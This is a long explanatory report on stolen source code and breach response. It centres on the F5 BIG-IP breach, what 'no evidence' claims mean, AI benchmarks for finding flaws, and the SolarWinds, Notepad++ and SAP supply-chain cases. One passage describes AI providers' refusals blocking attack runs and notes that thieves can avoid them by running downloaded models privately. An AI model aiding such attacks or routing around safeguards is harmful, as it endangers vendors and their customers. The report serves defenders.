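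F5 brought in CrowdStrike, Mandiant and others to investigate. It would not tell Help Net Security how long the intruders had been inside or whether it had detected them itself (*F5 data breach*, 2025). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the intruders had been there for at least 12 months. According to the headline of a later Bloomberg story, cited in a letter to F5 from US senator Bill Cassidy, the hackers had been in F5's systems "since 2023". If that is right, they were there for at least 587 days before they were discovered, counting from the last day of 2023.

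### Containing the intruder

After finding a suspicious login, investigators often prefer to watch quietly for a few days, find as many of the intruder's accounts and backdoors as they can, and close them all within a few hours. Disabling the account immediately often fails, because an intruder who has been inside for months probably has other ways in and will now know that someone is looking.

While the team waits to cut the intruders off, it needs laptops and chat accounts that have no connection to the company's network, because the intruders may be reading its email. Midnight Blizzard, for instance, read the email of Microsoft's security staff. Waiting also gives the intruders more time to copy things. If they are close to the build system or the code-signing key, the company should cut them off immediately, even though it will learn less.

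On an earnings call later that October, F5 (2025) said it had started its response on 9 August, with containment as the first priority, and had seen no new unauthorised activity since containment began. The technology news site The Stack reported that F5 replaced cryptographic keys and certificates two days before announcing the breach, about nine weeks after discovering it. One possible reason for the wait, though only a guess, is that customers can see when a signing key is replaced, so doing it sooner might have alerted the intruders. If the intruders had copied a key, the wait also gave them longer to use it.

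### Saving the logs before they expire

Companies delete logs on a schedule to save storage. On the day a company discovers an intrusion, it has to stop that deletion and copy the surviving logs to a place the intruders cannot reach. The logs should cover logins, repository servers, firewalls, cloud storage, backups and the servers that manage virtual machines.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) calls 90 days a standard period for keeping logs, and warns that this is too short to show the full scope of an intrusion that lasts nearly 400 days. The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasts 393 days, so investigators with 90 days of logs cannot see the first 303 days, or about 77% of the stay. If the intruder stayed for *D* days and the logs go back *L* days, the unseen share is (*D* − *L*) / *D*. The table applies this formula to the BRICKSTORM average and to the shortest stay at F5 that fits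 Bloomberg's headline. The retention periods in the table are examples, not F5's own.

| Logs kept for | Unseen share of a 393-day stay | Unseen share of a 587-day stay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 77% | 85% |
| 180 days | 54% | 69% |
| 365 days | 7% | 38% |

These shares measure time, not how much the intruder took. An intruder can copy every repository in one evening, and if that evening fell in the first 303 days, the logs have no record of it.

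Delay leaves even less of the intrusion visible in the logs. If the company in the 393-day case takes another 30 days to stop deleting old logs, it loses the records of 30 more days of the intrusion, and the share it cannot see rises to 85%. Customers also lose logs while they wait to be told. F5 announced its breach 67 days after discovering it, a delay the US Justice Department had approved. A customer with 90 days of logs who started looking on the day of the announcement could see back only to 17 July, about three weeks before F5 discovered the breach.

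### Listing the identities the intruder used

Investigators next work out which logins were the intruder's. They start with one suspicious login and note the device and network address it came from. They then look for every other account used from that device or address, and every other device or address those accounts logged in from. They repeat this until a round turns up nothing new. Shared addresses will pull in innocent accounts, which investigators can often clear most quickly by asking the employees whether they were working at the time of the login.

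Investigators have to check access by programs as well as by people. An intruder who controls an engineer's account can create an access token in the engineer's name, and on many services that token keeps working after the engineer changes their password. Build servers and other automated tools have their own accounts, often with permission to read every repository.

Forged logins are harder to find, because an intruder who has copied the identity server's keys can log in without contacting that server. Investigators can compare the repository server's login records with the identity server's. A login that the identity server has no record of approving may be forged.

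For each identity, investigators then write down the earliest suspicious use and everything that identity had permission to read. If logs are missing and nobody can tell what an account read in its first 303 days, the company has to assume that the intruder read everything the account could open.

### Reconstructing what left

A repository's history shows who changed the code but not who read it. Investigators need the repository server's download logs to find that out. A hosting service may delete these logs sooner than its other records, so a company should check how long they are kept before a breach happens.

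What the intruder now has depends partly on how they took the code. Most teams use a system called Git, in which developers "clone" a repository to get a full copy. A clone normally includes every past version, so it also contains any secrets that were later deleted. A ZIP download normally contains only one version. An intruder can also bypass the repository server by copying the virtual machine or the backup that stores the repositories. The repository server then has no record of a download, so investigators also have to check the logs of the virtual-machine manager and the backup system.

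Investigators next match downloads with data leaving the network. Firewalls can record how much data went to which address and when. The traffic is usually encrypted, so investigators match by size and time. For example, if an account downloads 2 GB of code at 02:10 and the same machine sends slightly less than 2 GB to an unfamiliar server at 02:40, the code very probably left the network.

Suppose an intruder's accounts could open 400 repositories, the surviving logs show that the intruder downloaded 35, and 12 of those downloads match outbound transfers. The company can then say that the intruder downloaded at least 35, that at least 12 very probably left the network, and that it cannot rule out the loss of all 400. If the company wrote only "some repositories" in its notice, it would be accurate but would hide this range.

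F5's phrase "certain portions" of the BIG-IP source code is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the intruders took only those portions, or that investigators could confirm the theft of only those. The second reading is safer for anyone deciding how to protect a BIG-IP device.

### Searching the stolen files

Investigators next make their own copy of what the intruder took and search it for anything that needs urgent action. They look for secrets first, including in past versions of the code. The company should cancel each secret as soon as investigators find it, since an attacker can use one within minutes. It should then check where anyone has used that secret since the earliest possible date of theft. If a stolen secret was used for an unexplained login, the investigation also has to cover the system where it was used.

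When intruders steal records of unfixed flaws, the vendor also needs to fix those flaws quickly. F5 prioritized fixing all the undisclosed high-severity flaws in BIG-IP, and released the updates on the day it announced the breach. A week later, in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), the company's security chief, Christopher Burger, confirmed that the updates fixed high-severity flaws in the information the intruders had accessed. A hurried reader could still think the stolen information was harmless, because F5 had also said that it knew of no undisclosed "critical or remote code vulnerabilities".

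Customer data takes longer to find because it can be outside the systems meant for it. At F5, the customer information was in the engineers' library, mainly in notes that staff used for troubleshooting, new features and bug fixes. F5 had no evidence that the intruders had accessed its customer database, its support cases or iHealth, a service that checks customers' BIG-IP systems. On 22 October, 74 days after the discovery, F5 was still reading through the library's files and had notified the customers it had identified so far.

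### What "no evidence of" means

F5 said that it had "no evidence" of several things:

- That anyone had modified its source code or its build and release systems.
- That the intruders had accessed its customer database, financial, support or iHealth systems.
- That they had accessed or modified the source code of NGINX, its web-server software.
- That they had accessed or modified two of its cloud services.

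"No evidence" means that people looked and found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to find something if it had happened. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that an intruder copied a particular repository, on one day that could equally be any of the 393. The logs cover the last 90 days and would certainly show the copying if it happened then. Finding nothing lowers the probability only from 50% to about 44%. If the logs covered the whole stay and had a 95% chance of showing the copying, finding nothing would lower it to about 5%. The company could truthfully write "no evidence" in both cases. (The numbers are illustrative.)

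Evidence of altered code, unlike evidence of copying, can outlast the logs, because a reviewer may still find a malicious change in the code itself. F5's statement about modification is therefore probably better supported than its statements about access. Two security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, also supported the modification statement. At NCC Group, 76 consultants spent a total of 551 person-days reviewing source code, but F5 chose which code they saw.

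Secondhand summaries tend to sound more certain than the original statements. The security company Rapid7 wrote that both firms reviewing F5's code had "confirmed no tampering" in the build systems or released files. But Help Net Security noted that both were still reviewing other code and parts of the build systems when F5 made its announcement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more careful to describe only what was known at the time, saying there was "currently no indication" that the breach had affected any customer's network.

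Burger said that F5's security controls had been "uneven", which is another reason for caution. He did not say that this applied to logging, but if it did, the part of the network with the fewest signs of an intruder may be the part where F5 recorded the least. Burger also said that F5 knew of no undisclosed critical flaws and no reports of attacks using undisclosed flaws, but he added "based on our investigation of available logs", a qualification that more companies should include.

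F5 still treated its findings as provisional. Its annual filing of November 2025, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, warned investors that new or different information about the scope of the breach could still emerge. Lawyers add such warnings routinely, but F5's spending suggests that a lot of work remained. F5's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) put incident costs at $3 million for the financial year that ended on 30 September. In its next quarterly report, F5 (2026) put them at $17.5 million for October to December alone. That report also disclosed a few government inquiries and a shareholder lawsuit. It referred readers to the November filing for details of the breach.

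### Sentences a breach notice can support

A company should write only what its records can support. The table gives common sentences, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Sentence in the notice | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| "The intruder copied files from this system." | Download records that match outbound transfers, or the stolen files themselves |
| "We found no evidence of access to this system." | A real search of that system's logs, and a statement of how far back they go |
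| "The intruder entered on this date." | Logs from before that date that would have shown an earlier entry |
| "The intruder copied only these files." | Complete logs for the whole stay, from every system that held a copy |
| "The intruder did not access this system." | Complete logs for the whole stay, or proof that the intruder had no route to the system |
| "No customer was harmed." | Evidence from the customers' own networks |

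F5's sentence about copied files belongs in the first row. Its statements about the customer database and NGINX belong in the second, but they lack the dates a reader would need to judge them. If a company in F5's position had 90 days of logs when it discovered the intruders on 9 August, it could write, "Our logs for the NGINX repositories begin on 11 May 2025 and show no access by the intruder. We cannot tell what happened before then." Few companies would want to publish the second sentence, but it tells customers that the logs can't rule out earlier access.

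### Noticing bulk copying early

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the company notices the copying within days. The simplest alarm counts how many repositories each account downloads each day. A developer normally works on a few, so an account that downloads 60 in an afternoon should be checked. Patient intruders can stay below any daily limit, and at five repositories a day they could take 400 in 80 days. Also counting the repositories each account has opened for the first time in the past three months would catch many of these intruders.

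Downloads from a new device are another warning sign, but they cause many false alarms because a developer who gets a new laptop has to download everything again.

A company can also put a different decoy secret (a fake password or key) in each important repository and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If an alarm goes off, the company can tell which repository the thief copied. This works even if the thief waits a year before trying the secret, by which time the download logs may be gone. It doesn't detect a thief who only reads the code to look for flaws.

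In a hypothetical example, a vendor has 1,000 developers who each work 250 days a year, or 250,000 developer-days in total. An alarm goes off when an account downloads more than 20 repositories in a day, and this happens for innocent reasons on 0.5% of developer-days. One intruder a year copies code in bulk, on a single day.

| Alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the intruder | Share of alarms that are real |
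|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 repositories in a day | 1,250 | 90% | About 1 in 1,400 |
| The same, from a new device | 250 | 60% | About 1 in 420 |
| Someone uses a decoy secret | 2 | 50% | About 1 in 5 |

The first alarm correctly stays silent on 99.5% of innocent days, but there are so many of them that it still produces five false alarms every working day. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take about 310 hours a year, which is manageable for a company of this size. The bigger problem is that an analyst who has dismissed a thousand false alarms is likely to dismiss the real one. One remedy is to have the system prompt the developer, on a separate device, to confirm the download, and to send an analyst only the cases where the developer denies it or doesn't reply.

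Limits on outbound traffic slow the copying. A repository server needs to send large amounts of data to developers and build machines but very little to the wider internet. If a company has 50 GB of code and lets that server send only 1 GB a day to outside addresses, copying all of it straight from the server would take 50 days. Intruders can get around this by sending the code through an engineer's laptop, so laptops need an alarm for large uploads. Intruders can also upload the code to their own account at a cloud provider that the company already uses. The firewall rule should therefore allow only the company's accounts at that provider, if the provider makes this possible.

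## What stolen source code lets an attacker do

An attacker can use some of the contents of a stolen repository within minutes and may never find a use for the rest. Once a vendor knows what the intruders copied, it should deal first with whatever they can use soonest. It should start with passwords, keys and other secrets that still work, then move on to reports of unfixed flaws, customers' configurations, the code for login and encryption, and finally everything else.

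### From possession to harm

An attacker can use live secrets in stolen code, such as passwords and keys, without further research. The thief searches the files for text that looks like a secret, tries each one on the service it belongs to, and logs in. An AI agent has gone from search to theft in under five minutes. When the SolarWinds intruders got into Microsoft's repositories in late 2020, their search terms suggested that they were trying to find secrets, according to Microsoft (2021). The company checked the current and past versions of the code in those repositories and found no live production credentials. Cancelling a secret makes it useless to the thief, unless they have already used it to get in somewhere else.

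A thief who steals a report of an unfixed flaw doesn't have to search for one. A good report describes the message that crashes the device, the affected versions and the function at fault. The thief still has to turn the crash into control of the device and find customers whose devices are reachable from the internet, which might take a skilled group days or weeks. The report stays useful until customers install the fix.

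A thief can learn from customers' configurations where an attack will work. One serious F5 flaw, for example, is exploitable only on BIG-IP devices with a particular access feature switched on. An outsider would have to probe for such devices, but a thief with the vendor's troubleshooting notes may already know which customers have them. The thief still needs a flaw or a login to do any damage, but a customer can't cancel a stolen network layout the way it can cancel a stolen password.

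Login code is worth studying because one mistake in it may let the attacker into every customer's device. The attacker traces how the program handles a login request, looks for a case the programmers overlooked, and tries to exploit it on a copy of the product. This can take weeks and may turn up nothing. In encryption code, the attacker looks for mistakes in how the program creates, stores or checks its keys, because a well-designed encryption method stays secure even when attackers can read its code.

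The rest of the code is usually the largest part of a theft and the least urgent. Many of its flaws help only an attacker who is already inside the device. It may be worth more to a competitor who wants to copy the product. (Apart from the five minutes, these times are rough judgements.)

### The argument that stolen code matters little

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers apply the same principle to software. A login system should depend on keys that its owner can change, because the owner can't undo what an attacker has learned about the design. Open-source software supports this argument in practice, since anyone can read the code of the Firefox browser and hundreds of millions of people use it.

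Microsoft (2020) disclosed on 31 December 2020 that the intruders had used an employee account to view source code, but that the account had no permission to change anything. Microsoft said that viewing the code "isn't tied to elevation of risk" because it makes code widely viewable inside the company, assumes that attackers know it, and does not rely on its secrecy.

In its final account, in February 2021, Microsoft reported that the intruders had also downloaded code for a few components of Azure (its cloud service), Intune (which manages companies' devices) and Exchange (its mail server). Some of the Azure code dealt with security and identity. In nearly all the repositories they entered, the intruders opened only a few files that came up in a search, and they never got into all the repositories for any one product.

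Kerckhoffs's principle is about design, though, and a vendor can follow it and still ship code with mistakes. Outsiders have had years to look for mistakes in open-source software, but few have had the chance with closed code. According to CPO Magazine's *Software Giant Admits That SolarWinds Hackers Viewed Microsoft Source Code*, Microsoft shares the code of most of its best-known products with only a few trusted customers and governments. Microsoft's own staff can read it, but most are presumably not looking for ways to break in.

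Public review of source code helps less than open-source enthusiasts sometimes suggest. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) cites Mozilla's report that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 flaws fixed in a single release of Firefox. In 2025 Mozilla had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. Firefox's code had been public for more than twenty years, and people had missed all of these flaws. Closed code that fewer people have examined could easily contain as many.

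Kerckhoffs's principle does not imply that losing secrets or bug lists is harmless. Source code can contain keys, as SC Media noted at the time, and the key is the one thing Kerckhoffs said must stay secret. A bug list shows attackers where the product is known to fail.

Stealing source code can also give attackers a head start, because they can begin reading it long before the vendor discovers the theft. When a company publishes its code, attackers and defenders can start reading on the same day. The head start was short at Microsoft, where the intruders first opened a file in late November and the company noticed them in December. At F5 it was at least a year, according to Bloomberg's sources.

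Microsoft's argument is fairly convincing for its own case, in which intruders spent a few weeks looking mostly at scattered files that held no working credentials. It is much weaker for F5, whose intruders stayed far longer and stole reports of unfixed flaws.

### Whether attackers used what they stole from F5

Attackers' use of stolen secrets is well documented. For instance, Midnight Blizzard used information from stolen email to get into Microsoft's repositories. It is much harder to find a proven case in which thieves discovered a flaw in stolen code and then used it to attack customers. One reason is that an attack on a flaw rarely shows how the attacker learned about it.

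The closest candidate is CVE-2025-53521, a flaw in BIG-IP's Access Policy Manager, which controls who can reach an organisation's applications. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of known flaws.) F5 disclosed and fixed the flaw on 15 October 2025, the day it announced the breach. It classed the flaw as denial of service, meaning that an attacker could stop the device from working but not take it over. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, said in *Multiple Vulnerabilities in F5 Products* (2025), published the same day, that it knew of no attacks on the flaws F5 had just fixed.

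In March 2026, F5 reclassified CVE-2025-53521, a flaw in its BIG-IP Access Policy Manager, as remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on the device without logging in. Its severity score rose from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10, according to NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026). SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE* reported that F5 said the flaw "has been exploited". CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it.

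The October fix also blocks the more serious attack, so customers who installed it promptly were safe unless attackers had reached them first. Ben Ronallo of the security company Black Duck said in SC Media's *F5 BIG-IP APM DoS bug exploited as an RCE* that others may have waited because of the original rating. According to CybelAngel's *PoisonedRefresh is the F5 Rootkit Your File Scanner Won’t Find*, 795 devices exposed to the internet were still vulnerable on 7 September 2026, almost eleven months after the fix. Paganini's *PoisonedRefresh* (2026) gives the same number but dates it only to "the time of disclosure".

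The theft came first, then the fix, and then the first public reports of attacks. Beazley Security inferred in *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* that attackers had used the stolen data, and Dataminr described a "high-probability connection" between the breach and the attacks.

Some evidence suggests that the files stolen from F5 described the BIG-IP APM flaw. F5 said in October 2025 that its updates fixed high-severity flaws described in the stolen information, and it had rated this flaw as high-severity. The flaw's catalogue entry, CVE Program's *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), lists its discovery as internal, so F5's engineers could well have had a report of it in their files. But F5 did not say that the stolen files described every flaw it fixed that month. F5 reserved the flaw's catalogue number on 3 October, 55 days after it discovered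 the intruders. Companies often reserve these numbers late, so the date doesn't show whether F5 knew about the flaw while the intruders were copying files.

Even if the thieves had a report of the flaw, other attackers could have found it independently by comparing the old version of BIG-IP with the fixed one, which was available from 15 October. An attack before that date would rule out this explanation, but Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that F5 has not said when the attacks began. According to CybelAngel, nobody has publicly named the attackers either.

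Sophos' *Dissecting a PHP web server rootkit* found that the malware looked for components specific to BIG-IP, so whoever wrote the malware evidently knew the product well. This is weak evidence of access to the source code, because anyone who obtains a BIG-IP device can study it. A link between the theft and the attacks is plausible but unproven.

In any case, the reclassification shows that a severity rating reflects only what the vendor's engineers have worked out so far. F5 had known about the flaw for at least five months before it learned how serious it was. A thief who spends longer on the same bug report may find a worse use for it. After a theft, the vendor should therefore treat every stolen crash report as a possible way to take over the device until its engineers have tried hard to rule that out.

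### How much source code helps an AI system find flaws

The most direct way to measure how much source code helps an attacker is to test AI agents on the same software with and without its source code. Two groups published such tests in autumn 2026.

Zhang and colleagues tested five agents on 13 Android apps. Each agent had two hours per run to produce an attack, working either from the compiled app, in which the makers had scrambled the function names, or from the app and its source code together. The researchers replayed each attack and ran hidden checks to see whether it broke one of the app's security rules. One rule was that no other app may report the phone's location to a home-automation system that unlocks the front door.

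The agents broke at least one rule in 28.8% of the test configurations when they did not have the source code, and in 32.8% when they did. They found 12 distinct flaws without the code and 17 with it. Seven of the flaws were found only with the code, and two only without it.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, studied 132 business-logic flaws, in which the program runs normally but lets the wrong person do something. In one case, an ordinary user could create an access token in an administrator's name. Six agents had 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt. All six did better when they could read the application's source code as well as use the running application, and the share of flaws found rose from 11.1% to 18.1%.

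Source code raised the success rate by about a seventh in the Android test and by more than three-fifths in the business-logic test. The tests differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the business-logic agents had no compiled program to analyze. Attackers targeting a cloud service also lack the compiled program, because it stays on the vendor's machines. Stolen source code is therefore probably more useful to them for a cloud service than for a device they can buy.

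Yang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes recognise software from their training. When the researchers restored product names to 20 of the applications, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Results on well-known open-source projects may therefore overstate how well an agent would do with private code it has never seen.

### What AI systems can do with only the compiled program

Attackers can already find many flaws without stealing source code. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents were given the vulnerable and fixed versions of each compiled program, but no source code or description of the flaw. Most of the tests used models with the safeguards disabled, to which the researchers had special access.

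| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Built a working attack | Average cost per flaw | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Including failed attempts, Codex cost about $141 per working attack. On a subset of 20 flaws, taking away the fixed version reduced the share it triggered from 90% to 55% and its rate of working attacks from 25% to 10%. Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw, so CVE-2025-53521 could have become dangerous in October without any help from the thieves.

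A stolen bug report can show attackers where to look before there is a fix, but it may add little once there is one. When Wijayadi and colleagues gave agents a written description of each flaw along with the fixed version, Kimi triggered slightly more flaws and Codex slightly fewer. Nobody seems to have measured the more important case, in which an agent has a bug report but no fix to compare.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested SLYP, an agent system that gives a language model tools for taking apart and debugging Windows programs. The test covered six models and 20 components of Windows, which is closed commercial software. With four of the models, SLYP found all 64 functions known to be vulnerable and raised between two and five false alarms. With the other two, it found 59 and 42. An older type of automated analysis found at most 35, with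 216 false alarms.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound. The researchers built the list of 64 largely from what the agents in the test had found, so it leaves out anything they all missed. The agents also had the debugging information that Microsoft publishes for its programs, which not every vendor provides. Better evidence comes from outside the test, where the project led to 39 previously unknown flaws being reported to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in rewards.

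For products that customers can install, AI has made keeping the source code secret a weaker defence, and stealing it gives attackers less of an advantage than it used to. But AI also makes stolen code easier to use. A group that once had time to read only the most promising files can now have AI agents read all of them.

Stolen engineering notes could speed this up, because a library of design notes like the one F5 lost explains much of the relevant code. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), which analyzed 200 attempts by four AI agents, reports that finding and understanding that code used more of the agents' processing than any other step. The notes would probably help less with reasoning about the flaw and designing an input to trigger it, where most of the failed attempts got stuck.

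AI companies' safeguards slow some attackers. In the Android test, the two agents that used Claude models refused in 25% and 42% of their runs. In a follow-up to the business-logic test, OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra. A thief who runs a downloaded model privately avoids both the refusals and the risk that an AI company notices the stolen code. One downloadable model, GLM 5.2, found 21% of the business-logic flaws when it had the source code, close to GPT-5.4's 25%.

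### How the vendor can search first

A vendor can use the same tools, and it always has the source. Its engineers only have to find and understand a flaw to fix it, while an attacker needs a working attack. The best agent in the CyberBinGym test could trigger 88% of the flaws but produced working attacks for only 20%.

The vendor's main difficulty is the number of warnings it has to check. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,442 warnings that AI-based and traditional tools had produced for open-source software and found that about 92% were false alarms. Some of the AI-based searches took days and cost more than $1,000. A thief can pursue a few promising warnings and ignore the rest, but a vendor that ignores a warning may leave a real flaw unfixed.

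Making the agent demonstrate each flaw before an engineer looks at it can reduce the checking. SLYP does this by writing a small program that crashes the target, and with the best model it succeeded in 27 of 40 cases. A vendor can look at the demonstrated flaws first, but it shouldn't discard the other warnings. Demonstration works less well for business-logic flaws, because nothing crashes when the wrong person gets access. For those, engineers have to write down who is allowed to do what, so that the agent has a rule to test.

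The vendor can also make undiscovered flaws harder to exploit. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that Codex had successfully attacked and rebuilt them with standard protections against memory errors. Codex then succeeded against only two. Some of the drop came from chance and technical failures, but switching on these protections is still one of the easiest steps a vendor can take, because the vendor doesn't have to know where the flaws are.

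After a theft, the search for vulnerabilities should start with code that the thief definitely copied and that handles messages from people who have not logged in.

### An example of the race

Suppose a stolen product contains 20 serious flaws that nobody has found. With the source, the thief has about a 3% chance each month of finding any given flaw. With only the compiled program, the chance would be 2%, a difference within the range of the two tests above. The vendor discovers the theft after 12 months and begins a search that has about a 10% chance each month of finding any given flaw. It then takes three months to write each fix and get customers to install it. (All these numbers are invented, and real customers don't all install a fix at once.)

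Let *a* be the thief's monthly search rate, *v* the vendor's, *h* the thief's head start in months, and *d* the delay between the vendor's discovery of a flaw and the installation of the fix. If both sides search at steady rates and independently of each other, the share of flaws that the thief finds while customers are still exposed is

1 − e^(−*a*(*h* + *d*)) × *v* / (*v* + *a*).

The exponential term is the chance that the thief misses a given flaw during both the head start and the delay. The fraction is the chance that the vendor finds the flaw before the thief does while both are searching.

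| Situation | Flaws the thief finds in time, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Thief has only the compiled program | 7.7 |
| Thief has the source code | 10.2 |
| Source code, but the vendor discovers the theft after 1 month | 6.4 |
| Source code, but the vendor searches three times as fast | 8.4 |
| Source code, but fixes reach customers in 1 month | 9.6 |
| Source code, and both sides search three times as fast | 16.0 |
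| Source code, but the vendor began searching a year before the theft and never stopped | 1.9 |

With the source code, the thief finds only about two and a half more flaws than with the compiled program. A stolen bug tracker could easily matter more. If it listed five further unfixed flaws, the thief would know about them on the first day. Finding five in the code would take nearly ten months.

Customers can be exposed for a long time to an attacker who knows about a flaw. On average, the vendor needs ten months of searching to find a given flaw. If the thief finds one in month 4 and the vendor starts searching in month 12, a vendor that takes the average time finds it in month 22. Customers then have the fix in month 25, after 21 months of exposure.

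If better AI makes both the thief and the vendor three times as fast after a theft, it helps the thief more, because the thief's head start and the delay in installing fixes stay the same length. Searching the code for flaws before a theft makes by far the largest difference, because most of them are gone by the time the thief arrives.

The formula probably understates the benefit of searching early, because it assumes the two sides find flaws independently. In the Android test, three of the 19 flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, so different agents often found the same flaws. A vendor that runs widely available agents on its code before a theft will probably fix many of the flaws that a thief using similar agents would have found first.

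## Checking whether the product was altered

An intruder who can change a vendor's code can add a flaw and let the vendor ship it, instead of searching for an existing one. A vendor whose source code was stolen therefore also has to check whether the product on its customers' machines still matches what its engineers wrote.

### Where malicious code can get in

An intruder can add malicious code in five main places:

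- In the repository, by submitting a change from a developer's account.
- In an outside component. Most products contain free components written by other people, and a vendor may build in a poisoned version.
- In the build system, by altering the code during a build.
- At the signing step, by signing a file of their own, either with a copied key or by submitting the file to the vendor's signing server.
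- On the update server, by sending customers a different file.

Checking the vendor's signature can catch a file swapped on the update server, but not code added at the other four points, because a valid signature proves only whose key signed the file.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a suite of programs for managing large networks. As the company investigated its breach, it moved the start date back. In January 2021 it gave the date as 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). By May, SolarWinds had found that the intruders had been inside its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, but it had not established how they got in.

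In October 2019, the intruders tested whether they could add code to an Orion release without anyone noticing. On 20 February 2020 they began adding a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program on the build server that did this:

1. It checked every second whether the server had started to compile software, which means turning source code into machine code.
2. If the software was Orion, it checked that one particular source file was the version it expected. A replacement that didn't fit could have made the build fail.
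3. It saved a copy of that file and put a version containing the backdoor in its place.
4. The server compiled the altered file along with the rest of Orion.
5. When the server had finished, the program put the original file back.

SolarWinds signed the altered software with its genuine certificate, according to CISA. The intruders had not changed the repository, so a reviewer who read every line of it would not have found the tampering. CrowdStrike noted that the intruders took great care to avoid failed builds, which developers would have investigated. Other vendors should treat an unexplained build failure as a possible sign of tampering.

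Customers could download the altered SolarWinds updates from late March to early June 2020, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting the intruders, who then decided which victims to pursue. SolarWinds said up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version and estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on a server with no internet access. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims.

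The lower figure is an estimate from a sample of internet address lookups. SolarWinds had reasons to prefer a low number, since it faced lawsuits and, later, a case from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. GAO repeats the figure but credits it to SolarWinds, so it isn't independent confirmation, though SolarWinds said that US government estimates were consistent with its own.

The intruders removed their code from the build system in June 2020, and SolarWinds learned of the attack only on 12 December, from an outside source. *SolarWinds' New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* discloses that two customers had earlier reported problems that may have been related. The company investigated one of these reports with the customer and two security firms, but none of them found the backdoor. SolarWinds would have had a much better chance of detecting the intrusion if it had compared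 each release with a clean rebuild. It could have noticed the intruders' test in October 2019, about five months before customers could download the backdoor.

### Notepad++

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. In 2025, attackers sent malicious updates to some of its users without changing its code. Rapid7 attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to Lotus Blossom, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

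The Notepad++ updater asks the project's website where to download the latest version. Attackers broke into the server that hosted this part of the website and gave selected users the address of a malicious file instead. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* explains that the updater ran the file because it did not check installers for a valid signature.

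The Notepad++ project published its hosting company's findings in February 2026, and CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces them. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, when the company updated its software during scheduled maintenance. But they still had passwords for the company's internal services, which they could have used to redirect users until 2 December. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that malicious updates continued into October, when the last ones were seen. An outside expert dated the end of the attack to 10 November. The project's maintainer, Don Ho, estimated that the compromise lasted from June to 2 December.

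Kaspersky saw attacks on about a dozen machines. The machines belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT services company in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. Kaspersky can normally see only machines that run its products, so the true number is probably higher.

If the project had checked its repository and rebuilt the editor, it would have found nothing wrong. The evidence was in the hosting company's logs and on the victims' machines.

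Since version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025, the updater has checked the installer's signature. Version 8.9.2 also checks a signature on the instructions that tell the updater what to download. Without the second check, an attacker could offer an old version of the editor that has a genuine signature but known flaws. Signed instructions prevent this only if the updater also refuses out-of-date instructions.

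### SAP

Many large organisations use software from the German company SAP for accounting, purchasing and personnel. On 26 November 2026, Der Spiegel reported that attackers had stolen SAP employees' access tokens and used them to copy and change source code on GitHub. The newsmagazine's source for this was an insider, according to Presse Augsburg's *SAP von IT-Sicherheitsvorfall betroffen*. Der Spiegel's sources also thought that AI agents might have helped the attackers.

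SAP has confirmed much less. *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had noticed suspicious activity, acted immediately and found "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer business data". That finding could be true even if the attackers had altered SAP's products, because it concerns customer data, not source code.

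The German news agency dpa saw part of an internal letter in which SAP told staff that the suspicious activity was on its GitHub platform. The letter is good evidence of where the attackers were, but the claim that they changed code still depends on Der Spiegel's insider. Handelsblatt, a business newspaper, reported that SAP had restricted access to GitHub, halted automated development processes and replaced its signing keys. It also said that SAP had told developers to check their own program archives for suspicious patterns, according to Help Net Security's *SAP stays tight-lipped on breach of its GitHub environment* (2026). A company would take these steps if it feared that someone had altered its code, but they are also sensible precautions.

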